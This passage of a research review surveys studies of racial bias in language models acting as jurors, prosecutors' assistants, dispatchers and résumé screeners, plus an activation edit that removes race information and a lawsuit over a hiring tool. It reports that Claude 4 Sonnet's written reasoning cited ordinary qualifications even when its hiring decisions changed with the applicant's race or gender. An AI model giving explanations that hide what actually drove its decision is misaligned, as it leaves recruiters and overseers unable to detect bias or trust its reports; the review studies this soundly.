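*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) gave models far more information. It reused an eight-page trial transcript, with opening and closing statements, testimony and jury instructions, from a 2023 study of human mock jurors by Fraser and colleagues. The defendant, accused of sexual assault, was Black or White, worked as a landscaper or a dentist, and had one accuser or five. The alleged assault was reported after 5, 20 or 35 years. GPT-4o, o1 (an early OpenAI reasoning model) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged all 24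 versions of the trial 32 times, giving 2,304 responses.

The odds of a guilty verdict (the chance of conviction divided by the chance of acquittal) were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 1.93. The models convicted in 21% of all responses, so they convicted White defendants roughly 6 to 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The human jurors in the original study were also harsher on White defendants. Race mattered much less than the number of accusers, since five accusers multiplied the odds of conviction by 18.

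The two OpenAI models rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty, while Claude showed no significant difference. Claude's verdicts provide little further evidence, because the published regression implies that it almost never convicted anyone. For the guilt ratings, the manuscript reports the same test results for race as for reporting delay, which looks like a copying error, so the odds ratio for verdicts is a safer guide.

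Sun and colleagues tested several explanations that psychologists have offered for the human result:

- Jurors may overcorrect because they are afraid of seeming racist.
- They may see sexual assault as a typically White crime, as people did in some earlier studies.
- They may judge members of their own group more harshly for bringing shame on it, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Most of the human jurors were White.
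- They may simply find the White defendant less believable.

Before giving a verdict, each model gave ratings from 1 to 7 for how typical a sex offender the defendant was, its worry about appearing racist, its shame at the defendant's behaviour and his credibility. The researchers checked whether race changed each rating and whether the rating predicted the model's estimate of guilt. Typicality, shame and credibility each accounted for part of the racial difference in those estimates.

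Overcorrection remains a possible explanation, though the result was less clear. The models reported much more worry about appearing racist when the defendant was Black, but this worry had almost no relation to how guilty they rated him. It did not explain the racial difference when the researchers tested it alone, although it was significant when they tested all the explanations together.

These findings are weak evidence about the cause of the bias. Race was only weakly related to the ratings of typicality and shame. A model that already leans towards "guilty" may rate the defendant as more shameful and less credible to match, so the ratings may not explain the judgement. It is also doubtful that a language model's report of shame measures anything, and Sun and colleagues accept that their question may have been a poor one. The questions did not create the bias, though, because a pilot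 study without them had found bias in the same direction.

The bias disappeared when the comparison was visible to the models. Sun and colleagues showed them two transcripts that differed only in the defendant's race and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. Neither OpenAI model showed a racial bias, and Claude mostly refused to choose.

All 2,304 responses concern one trial. Running it many times gives a precise answer about that trial but can't show whether the models would also be harsher on White defendants accused of robbery or drug dealing.

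### Charging memos

A prosecutor decides whether to charge a suspect, drop the case or offer a diversion programme, such as treatment or counselling, instead of prosecution. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) expected to find racial bias when a language model helped with this decision. They randomly chose 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. Each report appeared with 15 names common among Black men and 15 common among White men, and also stated the suspect's race. The researchers wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional search or a negative drug test.

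The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had replaced long before the study appeared. It wrote more than 140,000 legal memos, some for a prosecutor and some for a defence lawyer who wanted to know what the prosecutor would do. Each memo came with a score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant a recommendation to file charges.

Scores were 0.45 points higher for White suspects than for Black suspects, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 points harsher on White suspects to 0.3 points harsher on Black suspects. The researchers estimate that the test could detect a difference of between 0.9 and 2.5 points, so this is a strong null result for these 20 reports. It is weaker evidence about other reports, because the calculation treats nearly 600 combinations of name and report as separate cases.

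The model did have a strong tendency to recommend prosecution. The table shows the average scores that the study's regression implies for reports with no added flaw and for reports with a severe one.

| Prompt | No added flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Short, from a prosecutor | 88 | 60 |
| Short, from a defence lawyer | 85 | 70 |
| Detailed, from a prosecutor | 81 | 49 |
| Detailed, from a defence lawyer | 74 | 39 |

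With a short prompt, the model still recommended charges on average when a flaw was severe enough to undermine the whole case. Milder flaws lowered the scores for detailed prompts by only 4 to 6 points. In one drug case, a defence memo predicted that prosecutors would go ahead, although it acknowledged that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

It is harder to say that the scores were too high for the reports without added flaws, because every report described an arrest and the study did not compare the model's advice with what prosecutors did in the same cases. The model gave an average score of 68.5 to a high school student caught with a marijuana vape, and 70.9 to someone accused of shoplifting goods worth $13. Pulvino and colleagues point out that many prosecutors' offices no longer charge offences like these.

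The researchers suspect that the tendency to prosecute comes from the training text. Charges and guilty pleas leave long written records, while dismissed cases leave few, so a model may learn that an arrest normally leads to a prosecution. They also suggest that this tendency may have been strong enough to hide a smaller racial bias, and that newer models could respond more to subtle signs of race. The experiment provides no evidence for either idea.

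A tool that treats every suspect alike can still produce unequal results. Suppose police arrest 200 in every 10,000 Black residents of a city and 100 in every 10,000 White residents, and a drafting tool raises the share of arrests that lead to charges from 60% to 80% for both groups. The tool would then add 40 prosecutions per 10,000 Black residents and 20 per 10,000 White residents. A paired audit would find no bias in the tool, because the difference comes from the arrests.

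### Jurors with a political outlook

Sun and colleagues had their models play jurors with no particular identity. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, gave 20 newer models detailed characters to play, such as a young White woman in Chicago who works at a law firm and has attended Black Lives Matter protests. The models played twelve such jurors, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and made more than 400,000 decisions on 500 invented criminal cases.

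GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it, such as a wealthy and successful member of a minority group. The study measured how well a juror and a defendant matched by multiplying two scores:

background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's appeal to that ideology

Both scores run from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal). A defendant likely to win liberal sympathy might score +4. The fit is then 12 with a liberal juror at +3 and −12 with a conservative juror at −3.

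In nearly all the models, simulated jurors were more lenient when a defendant's background suited the juror's politics and harsher when it did not. This match had a more consistent effect than the emotion or remorse in the defendant's courtroom statement. Conservative jurors also gave more severe verdicts than liberal ones, as some studies of human jurors have found.

Wu's experiment can't measure a racial gap, because the defendants' race varies together with their wealth, work and family. The setup also partly produces the result. A language model scored each defendant's political appeal, and another language model playing a liberal or a conservative is likely to share the same stereotypes, although a sociologist checked the scores. Still, if the character in the prompt changes which defendants a model favours, it could also change the direction of a racial gap. According to Wu, some lawyers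 have begun to rehearse their cases in front of simulated juries, and a lawyer who describes the jurors badly may prepare for the wrong prejudice.

### Police calls and Chinese sentences

The direction of the bias can change from one case to the next, even when the racial cue and the role stay the same. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how eleven models responded to five emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Each call had two versions, one that described the suspect as a Black man and one that gave no race.

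For three of the calls (a bicycle theft, a stabbing and a street fight), the description made no detectable difference overall. When a caller reported a drunk and aggressive man outside a bar, five of the eleven models escalated the English-language call if the man was Black, and none did the reverse. When a caller reported a man following them home at night, seven models treated the English-language call as less serious if the man was Black.

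A milder response favours the suspect, who may have done nothing wrong, but it could leave a frightened caller without help. The comparison was with a person of no stated race, as in several of the medical audits, so the models might have reacted the same way to a White man.

In the largest sentencing experiment, *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 real Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity or sex, or whether the trial was public. They then had sixteen models pass sentence and compared the prison terms each model gave to different versions of the same case. The biases were larger for personal characteristics than for other details.

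Two of the experiment's findings concern how bias changes between models, although it does not compare Black and White defendants. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly fairer. Models that came closer to the real judges' sentences tended to have larger biases. One would expect this if the judges' sentences were biased and the more accurate models had learned to reproduce them.

### Offence, cue and role compared

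| Study | Offence | Cue | Role of the model | Group it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Unspecified crime, murder | Dialect | Deciding guilt, deciding the sentence | Speakers of standard English |
| Sun and colleagues | Sexual assault | Defendant's race in the transcript | Juror | Black defendants |
| Pulvino and colleagues | Shoplifting, drug offences | Stated race and a name | Lawyer's assistant | No difference detected |
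| *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* | Five kinds of emergency call | Stated race or none | Police dispatcher | Depends on the call |

These studies all differ from one another in more than one respect, so we cannot be certain which difference changed the direction of the bias. The best evidence concerns the cue used to signal race. Dialect shifted verdicts by several points in the version of GPT-3.5 that Hofmann and colleagues tested, while names and stated race barely changed scores in a close relative of that model that Pulvino and colleagues tested. Hofmann and colleagues also found that individual models praised Black people when the prompt named the group but described speakers of AAE with contempt. However, that comparison used descriptions of people, and none of these studies ran the same trial with both kinds of cue.

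The offence is a plausible explanation for the bias against White defendants, given the stereotype that Sun and colleagues found in their models' answers. Testing this would require rerunning the same transcript with a crime that people associate with Black offenders. The gap should shrink or reverse if the offence is the cause, but stay much the same if the models are correcting for bias whenever they see that a defendant is Black.

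The strength of the evidence may also matter. Sun's trial was a close case: the average ratings of the probability of guilt were about 64%, so a small change in either direction could change the verdict. Most of Pulvino's reports scored far above the threshold where the recommendation would have changed. In Hofmann's trials, the models had only the defendant's words as evidence.

### Simulated verdicts and real courts

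Some of these researchers use models in place of human jurors, but models and people reach verdicts differently. Sun's models rated guilt slightly higher on average than Fraser's human jurors did, yet they convicted in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for the humans. The models also agreed with one another much more than the humans did. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) conclude that current models do not adequately simulate how jurors reason, although further training on the answers of human mock jurors made an open model considerably more accurate.

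Models can differ even more from professional judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant swayed the judges, although the law required them to ignore it. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had in the earlier experiment. The test did not vary race, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's bias as an estimate of a judge's. When real judges in Virginia departed from risk scores, as they were free to do, they tended to favour White defendants, the reverse of what Sun's simulated jurors did.

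A model's bias could reach the courts through documents it helps write. Pulvino and colleagues report that some prosecutors' offices already use AI to draft charging documents, and that one company promises to produce a first draft of the charges and do a day's work in an hour. A busy prosecutor may accept the draft without checking whether a search in the case was legal. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and requires a person to make the final decision. This requirement offers less protection if people tend to accept the software's suggestions.

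### Hiding race from prosecutors

Some prosecutors in California use language models to remove race from police reports before they decide whether to charge someone. A 2022 state law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a report without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a free program they developed for this job. It uses GPT-4.1 to find the narrative in a police report and black out the relevant words. In 2025, prosecutors in half of California's 58 counties used it on at least 119,030 cases.

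Redaction is harder than searching for certain words, because "black" may describe a suspect or a car, and "Will" may be a name or a verb. An early version of bc2 also missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. Walia and colleagues tested the current version on 1,067 reports from across the country. Before redaction, 98.2% of the reports contained at least one item that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove. After redaction, 3.3% still did. The developers tested their own program and improved it using the same reports, so the error rate on new reports may be higher.

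They then tested how well someone could still guess the suspect's race. They had another language model, Grok 4.3, look for clues in 1,445 reports, and used those clues to predict whether the person arrested was White. Most other models they tried were reluctant to guess anyone's race, possibly because of post-training. The table shows how often the prediction would correctly pick out the non-White person from a pair arrested in the same county, one White and one non-White. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

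| Information available | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full report | 82% |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 70% |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 63% |
| County, alleged offence and a few basic features of the text | 53% |

The bc2 program does better than the legal minimum because it also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour. The last row shows roughly the best that any redaction could achieve, since a prosecutor has to know the county and the alleged crime. The legal minimum leaves 17 points of avoidable information, and bc2 removes 7 to 8 of those points (43%). Walia and colleagues recommend that California add locations and more physical descriptions to its list.

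Redacted reports would still contain dialect. Walia and colleagues think that a report should keep quotations in African American English as the person spoke them, because a prosecutor needs the exact words. This is reasonable for a human reader, but dialect is the cue that biased the models in Hofmann's experiment. A prosecutor's office that used a language model to draft charges from redacted reports could therefore bring back some of the bias it was trying to remove.

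Hiding race may also lead prosecutors in a county where most people arrested are Black to assume that every unnamed suspect is Black. Walia and colleagues warn that this could result in equal but harsher treatment for all suspects.

Redacting race can do little to change who gets charged if race has little effect on charging decisions, and studies of real prosecutors disagree about how large that effect is. Walia and colleagues have completed a randomised trial of race-blind charging, but their 2026 paper does not give the results.

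## Hiring: how the direction changed with newer models and realistic detail

Hiring studies show more clearly than the audits of criminal judgments how bias changes between generations of models, because Gao and colleagues gave the same résumé test to fourteen language models released between 2023 and 2026, whereas the criminal audits gave different tasks to different models. The oldest model favoured applicants with White names. The other thirteen favoured applicants with Black names or showed no clear gap. Another experiment found much larger gaps in favour of Black applicants when the prompt described a real company. However, a screening tool that 156 employers used recommended Black applicants less often than White ones, even though it did not receive applicants' names.

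### Fourteen models, one test

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, from a mix of companies similar to the mix in Kline's audit of large US employers. For each advertisement they made four pairs of candidate profiles, or 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model saw one profile at a time, along with the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date. It had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview.

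GPT-3.5 Turbo passed only the White-named profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-named profile in 443. These split pairs give the gap:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names

The standard error is 0.15 points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. The gap almost exactly matches the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 passed 91%. It rejected about 10% of the Black-named profiles and 8% of the White-named ones, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by roughly a quarter.

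| Model | Released | Profiles passed | Pairs where only the White name passed | Pairs where only the Black name passed | Names it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | White, by 2.12 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | No clear gap |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | Black, by 0.61 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black, by 3.01 points |
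| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | No clear gap |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | Black, by 0.70 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | Black, by 0.37 points |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | No clear gap |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | Black, by 1.04 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | Black, by 0.40 points |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | Black, by 1.04 points |
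| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | Black, by 0.67 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | Black, by 1.60 points |

The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the testing of fourteen models. That leaves seven models that favour Black names and six with no clear gap. Many of the fourteen are small, cheap versions, and the companies' strongest models might behave differently.

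A model with no racial gap may still change its answer when the name changes. gpt-oss 120B gave the two names different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but it favoured the White name nearly as often as the Black one. Gemma 4 gave different answers in only 547 pairs, and about two-thirds of those favoured the Black name. An applicant's name was therefore more likely to decide the outcome with gpt-oss, although only Gemma had a racial gap.

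Some of these splits may be noise. The researchers turned randomness off but do not report running any prompt twice to check that the answer stayed the same. gpt-oss also passed 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference, since both tests used the same advertisements and instructions.

### One model for 2023

The claim that the bias reversed between generations depends on GPT-3.5, the only model in the test from before 2024. Other audits of models from that period found biases in both directions. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured Black people when the prompt stated race, while Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4's advice tended to disadvantage people with Black names. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2023 résumé study by Veldanda and colleagues found no detectable bias by race or gender.

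In another test, Gaebler and colleagues' audit of Texas teaching applications, GPT-3.5 rated versions with Black, Hispanic and Asian names higher than those with White names. Its bias was about average for the eight models tested.

GPT-3.5 still favoured minority applicants after each change Gaebler and colleagues made to the test. They reworded the prompt four times, dropped the request for a written summary, and removed the interview transcripts so that the model saw only a résumé. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The wording of the prompt and the length of the application therefore probably do not explain the conflict with Gao's result.

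The kind of job might explain the difference between the studies, as might the version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times. The two studies also measured different things. GPT-3.5 rejected only 9% of Gao's profiles, so the gap in that study concerns the applicants it rated weakest. Gaebler and colleagues compared average ratings, which depend on every applicant. A model could rate Black applicants slightly higher on average and still reject more of them at the bottom of the scale.

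Gao's test is good evidence that GPT-3.5 favoured White names for entry-level jobs and that later models generally do not, but weak evidence that language models in general favoured White applicants in 2023.

### Post-training as an explanation

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their account, early models copied the bias in the text they had learned from, later training pushed models past equality into favouring minority names, and newer methods are now bringing them back towards neutrality. They did not test this hypothesis. One test would be to run the same résumés through a base model and its post-trained version.

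They find some support for this in the gender results. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. They report that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women's names, as one would expect if the same kind of training had caused both. But the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models, and close to zero without GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women and no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and only a modest gender gap.

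It is also doubtful that newer models have returned to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, going from favouring White names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 and then to no clear gap. But the three 2026 models from other companies all significantly favoured Black names, and GLM-5.1, the most recent of all, had the second-largest gap in that direction. Meta's two models differ in both size and age, so either could explain the newer one's smaller gap.

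### Adding a company to the prompt

Gao's profiles were short and his prompts included little about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested prompts more like those a company might write. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The published figures average over all four.

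The models showed little or no bias when given only a résumé and an instruction. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

| Prompt | Models | Difference in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé and instruction only | Four open models | About 2 points or less |
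| With details of Meta, yes-or-no answer | Mistral Small 24B | Favours Black applicants by 11 points |
| With details of Meta, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours Black applicants by 6 to 9 points |
| With details of Meta, reasoning before the answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None measurable |
| With details of Meta, reasoning and the top-10% rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Favours Black applicants |

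The researchers switched to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points, though single combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Details of General Motors and the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

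Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured Black names by 0.37 points in Gao's test and by at least 6 in this one. Gao's prompts also named the employer and the location, so those two details alone probably don't account for the difference. The culture description, the longer résumés and the instruction against bias remain possible causes.

### Why the gaps appeared

Karvonen and Marks first suspected that the culture description caused the gaps. Meta's careers page includes phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", which a model might take as a request to hire more minority applicants. They deleted all such phrases and kept the passages about long-term impact, respect for colleagues and building new products. The gaps stayed about the same size, so the diversity language was not the main cause, and they did not find another cause.

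The racial gap may have changed size partly because the number of borderline applicants changed. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and adds two points for a Black name. This changes the decision only for people who would otherwise fall up to two points short of the pass mark. If 1% of applicants are in that range, the gap in pass rates is 1 percentage point, and if 8% are, it is 8 percentage points. Company details and strict selection can make a model more demanding, which moves the pass mark to a score range with more or fewer applicants. The gap could then grow or vanish even if the model's preference stayed the same. This would not explain why the preference favours Black applicants.

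The instructions against bias may even have contributed. They cannot be the whole cause, because each appeared in both the simple and the realistic prompts, but models might overcorrect when a warning about discrimination appears next to a company's values. The main results cannot settle this, because every realistic prompt in them included an instruction.

The instructions did not prevent the bias. GPT-3.5 also still favoured minority applicants when Gaebler and colleagues told it to follow federal guidelines on employment discrimination. Karvonen and Marks argue that an employer cannot foresee every combination of job, company and applicant, so an instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another. An instruction also leaves the information about race inside the model, where it can still affect the decision.

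The models' explanations would also have given a recruiter no reason to suspect bias. The researchers searched the written reasoning for references to race or gender, and had GPT-4o check it too, but found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed. In every case, its reasoning cited ordinary qualifications.

Realistic detail does not always produce gaps this large. Karvonen and Marks cite a bigger study by An and colleagues, which included job descriptions and locations and found racial and gender biases of only 1 to 2 points. Karvonen and Marks's own prompts usually lacked the detailed job description that any real employer would supply, and their résumés came from a single field.

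### Editing race out of the activations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models themselves. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so that moving the activations one way makes the text "more White" to the model and moving them the other way makes it "more Black". The edit moves every applicant to the same neutral point along that direction:

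1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about White people and about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages w and k.
2. Subtract k from w. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that naturally vary a lot don't dominate, and rescale the whole list to a length of 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: m = ½(w·u + k·u). The product w·u measures how far w lies along u.
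4. When the model reads a résumé, replace its activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − m)u.

The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every token and in every layer. The model needs no retraining.

This example does the calculation with two numbers instead of thousands and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If the White average is (9, 8) and the Black average is (1, 2), the difference is (8, 6), with length 10, so u is (0.8, 0.6). Along this direction, the White average is at 12, the Black average is at 2, and the midpoint is 7.

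For example, the White-named copy of a résumé has activations (10, 5), which lie at 11. The edit moves it back by 4, to (6.8, 2.6). The Black-named copy of the same résumé has activations (2, −1), which lie at 1. The edit moves it forward by 6, also to (6.8, 2.6). The two copies are now identical to the model, and the edit preserves information in other directions, such as the applicant's experience. In a real model, the copies also differ slightly in those other directions, so a small gap can remain.

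The edit cut the gaps in the four open models to under 2.5 points in every test and under 1 point in most. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had derived the direction from invented scenarios. It also worked when they removed the names and instead added membership of a college alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges differ in more than race, but an edit aimed at race would not have reduced this gap unless race was part of the reason for it.

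Removing information about race and gender can damage a model. Setting the position along the race and gender directions to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Using the midpoint instead did much less harm. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one.

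Ahsan and Wallace had less success with medical decisions, where switching off selected race-related features barely changed the answers. Karvonen and Marks shifted the activations in every layer, which may be why their edit had more effect. Another possible reason is that medical notes mix race with facts that matter to the diagnosis. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is better.

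An employer can edit activations only in a model whose internal workings it can access. Companies that use GPT, Claude or Gemini over the internet would need the developer to do it.

### A hiring tool in use

All of these experiments used invented hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions made between 2018 and 2022 with a tool from the company pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions.

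The tool scores applicants on how they play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and altruism. It is not a language model and does not read résumés. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. Applicants who play more like the employees get higher scores, and the tool recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are very likely to reject anyone it does not recommend.

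Among applicants who reported their race, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for White applicants was 5.8 percentage points higher than the rate for Black applicants.

US regulators use a rule of thumb to decide when such a difference deserves investigation. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below four-fifths counts as adverse impact if it is statistically significant. Here the ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

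Bommasani and colleagues argue that the rule applies to each job separately, because a person applies for a particular job. Pooling can hide large gaps, as in this invented case with 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 60 | Black applicants have the higher rate |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
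| Both together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, against Asian applicants in 5.3%, and against White applicants in 0.5%. These figures allow for the number of positions tested, so chance is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives these as percentages of applicants, but they are percentages of applications.) If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group in those positions, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

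New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's worked example seems to pool data from different employers. An audit done that way could miss the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not state their race, and the study had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. It therefore can't show whether the tool passed over good Black applicants, or whether a fairer tool would have served the employers equally well. Game-based tests may also differ from résumé screening, and the data predate the wide use of language models.

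A biased tool can also reject the same person repeatedly when many employers use it. Among people who applied to four positions screened by the same vendor's tool, 10% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. In Kline's data on 108 companies, by contrast, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

### Favoured in pairs, behind in practice

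Newer language models favour Black applicants in name-swap tests, while the pymetrics tool favoured White applicants. These results are compatible because they concern different systems. A name-swap test of the pymetrics tool would find no gap, because the tool does not use names as input.

A single system can favour Black applicants in matched pairs yet recommend a smaller share of Black applicants than White applicants overall. For example, a model might recommend 60% of the résumés it judges strong and 20% of those it judges weak when the name is White, and 62% and 22% when the name is Black. If it judges half of White applicants' résumés strong but only 30% of Black applicants', it will recommend 40% of White applicants and 34% of Black applicants.

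- White applicants: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
- Black applicants: 0.3 × 62% + 0.7 × 22% = 34%

In a paired audit, this model favours Black applicants by 2 points. Its real decisions favour White applicants by 6 points, because the difference in résumés puts Black applicants 8 points behind and the effect of the name offsets only 2. Something similar may have happened with the Texas teachers. When Gaebler and colleagues counted a rating of 4 as a pass, GPT-3.5 passed White applicants more often, although it favoured Black names in matched applications. The pass rates were too imprecise to confirm this.

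The 8-point gap may or may not reflect real differences in ability. Earlier discrimination can weaken Black applicants' résumés, and the model may reward traits that have little to do with the job. A system built to find people who resemble current employees can favour the racial group that already holds most of the jobs, even if the traits those employees share do not make them better workers. Bommasani and colleagues could not test whether this caused the gaps at pymetrics. The company had tried to remove bias from each model during training, but this evidently did not work for every position.

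### The Workday lawsuit

A similar claim about training on existing employees is before a US court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, that the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. The plaintiffs also argue that Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants linked to Morehouse in their experiment, but they did not test Workday's software.

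The judge rejected the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate impact claim go ahead. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring the case as a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined an age discrimination claim. Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that for most of the group there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminated.

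### Unfair preference or justified correction

If a model favours Black applicants in matched pairs, some people will see discrimination and others a useful correction. Gao and colleagues take the first view, arguing that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Karvonen and Marks likewise treat any gap between matched résumés as a fault to remove.

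The argument for giving Black applicants some extra credit is that résumés can reflect earlier discrimination. If past employers unfairly turned a Black applicant down, a model that judges résumés alone will rank her below an equally able White applicant. The extra credit would bring the decision closer to one based on ability.

A model's preference for Black names might also offset bias among the recruiters who read the applications it passes, but most of the gaps in Gao's test are too small for this. If a model passed 51% of Black applicants and 49% of White ones, and recruiters then contacted 23.0% and 25.1% of them, as employers did in Kline's audit, 11.7% of Black applicants and 12.3% of White ones would be contacted. The model would have to favour Black applicants by about 4.4 points to make these rates equal. But a minority of companies did much of the discriminating in Kline's study,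 so a preference of that size would be too small at those companies and too large at many others.

Opponents can also object that the correction helps the wrong people. A model that responds to names helps a Black applicant from a wealthy family who has a distinctively Black name, but not a Black applicant who has faced discrimination and has a name common among White people. It also disadvantages individual White applicants who may have had no advantage. In the United States, giving an applicant credit for race would probably count as disparate treatment, whichever race it favoured.

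Even if hiring should correct for earlier discrimination, the measured gaps are a poor way to do it. They range from almost nothing to 3 points between models on one test, and from about 2 points to 11 within one model when the prompt includes a company description. Nothing suggests that applicants to Meta suffered five times as much earlier discrimination as applicants in the simple test. No employer chose these preferences, and the models' explanations don't reveal them. To set a deliberate correction, an employer would have to estimate how far résumés understate Black applicants' ability. That requires data on how people perform once hired, which none of these studies had.

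Employers can also reduce unequal results without giving anyone credit for race. They can check which criteria predict good work, drop those that do not, and compare several equally accurate models to find one with a smaller gap. US law on disparate impact has encouraged this. That encouragement may weaken because a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of disparate-impact liability, though Bommasani and colleagues write that the order's effect on employment law is still unclear.

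## How race is signalled: names, dialect and explicit labels

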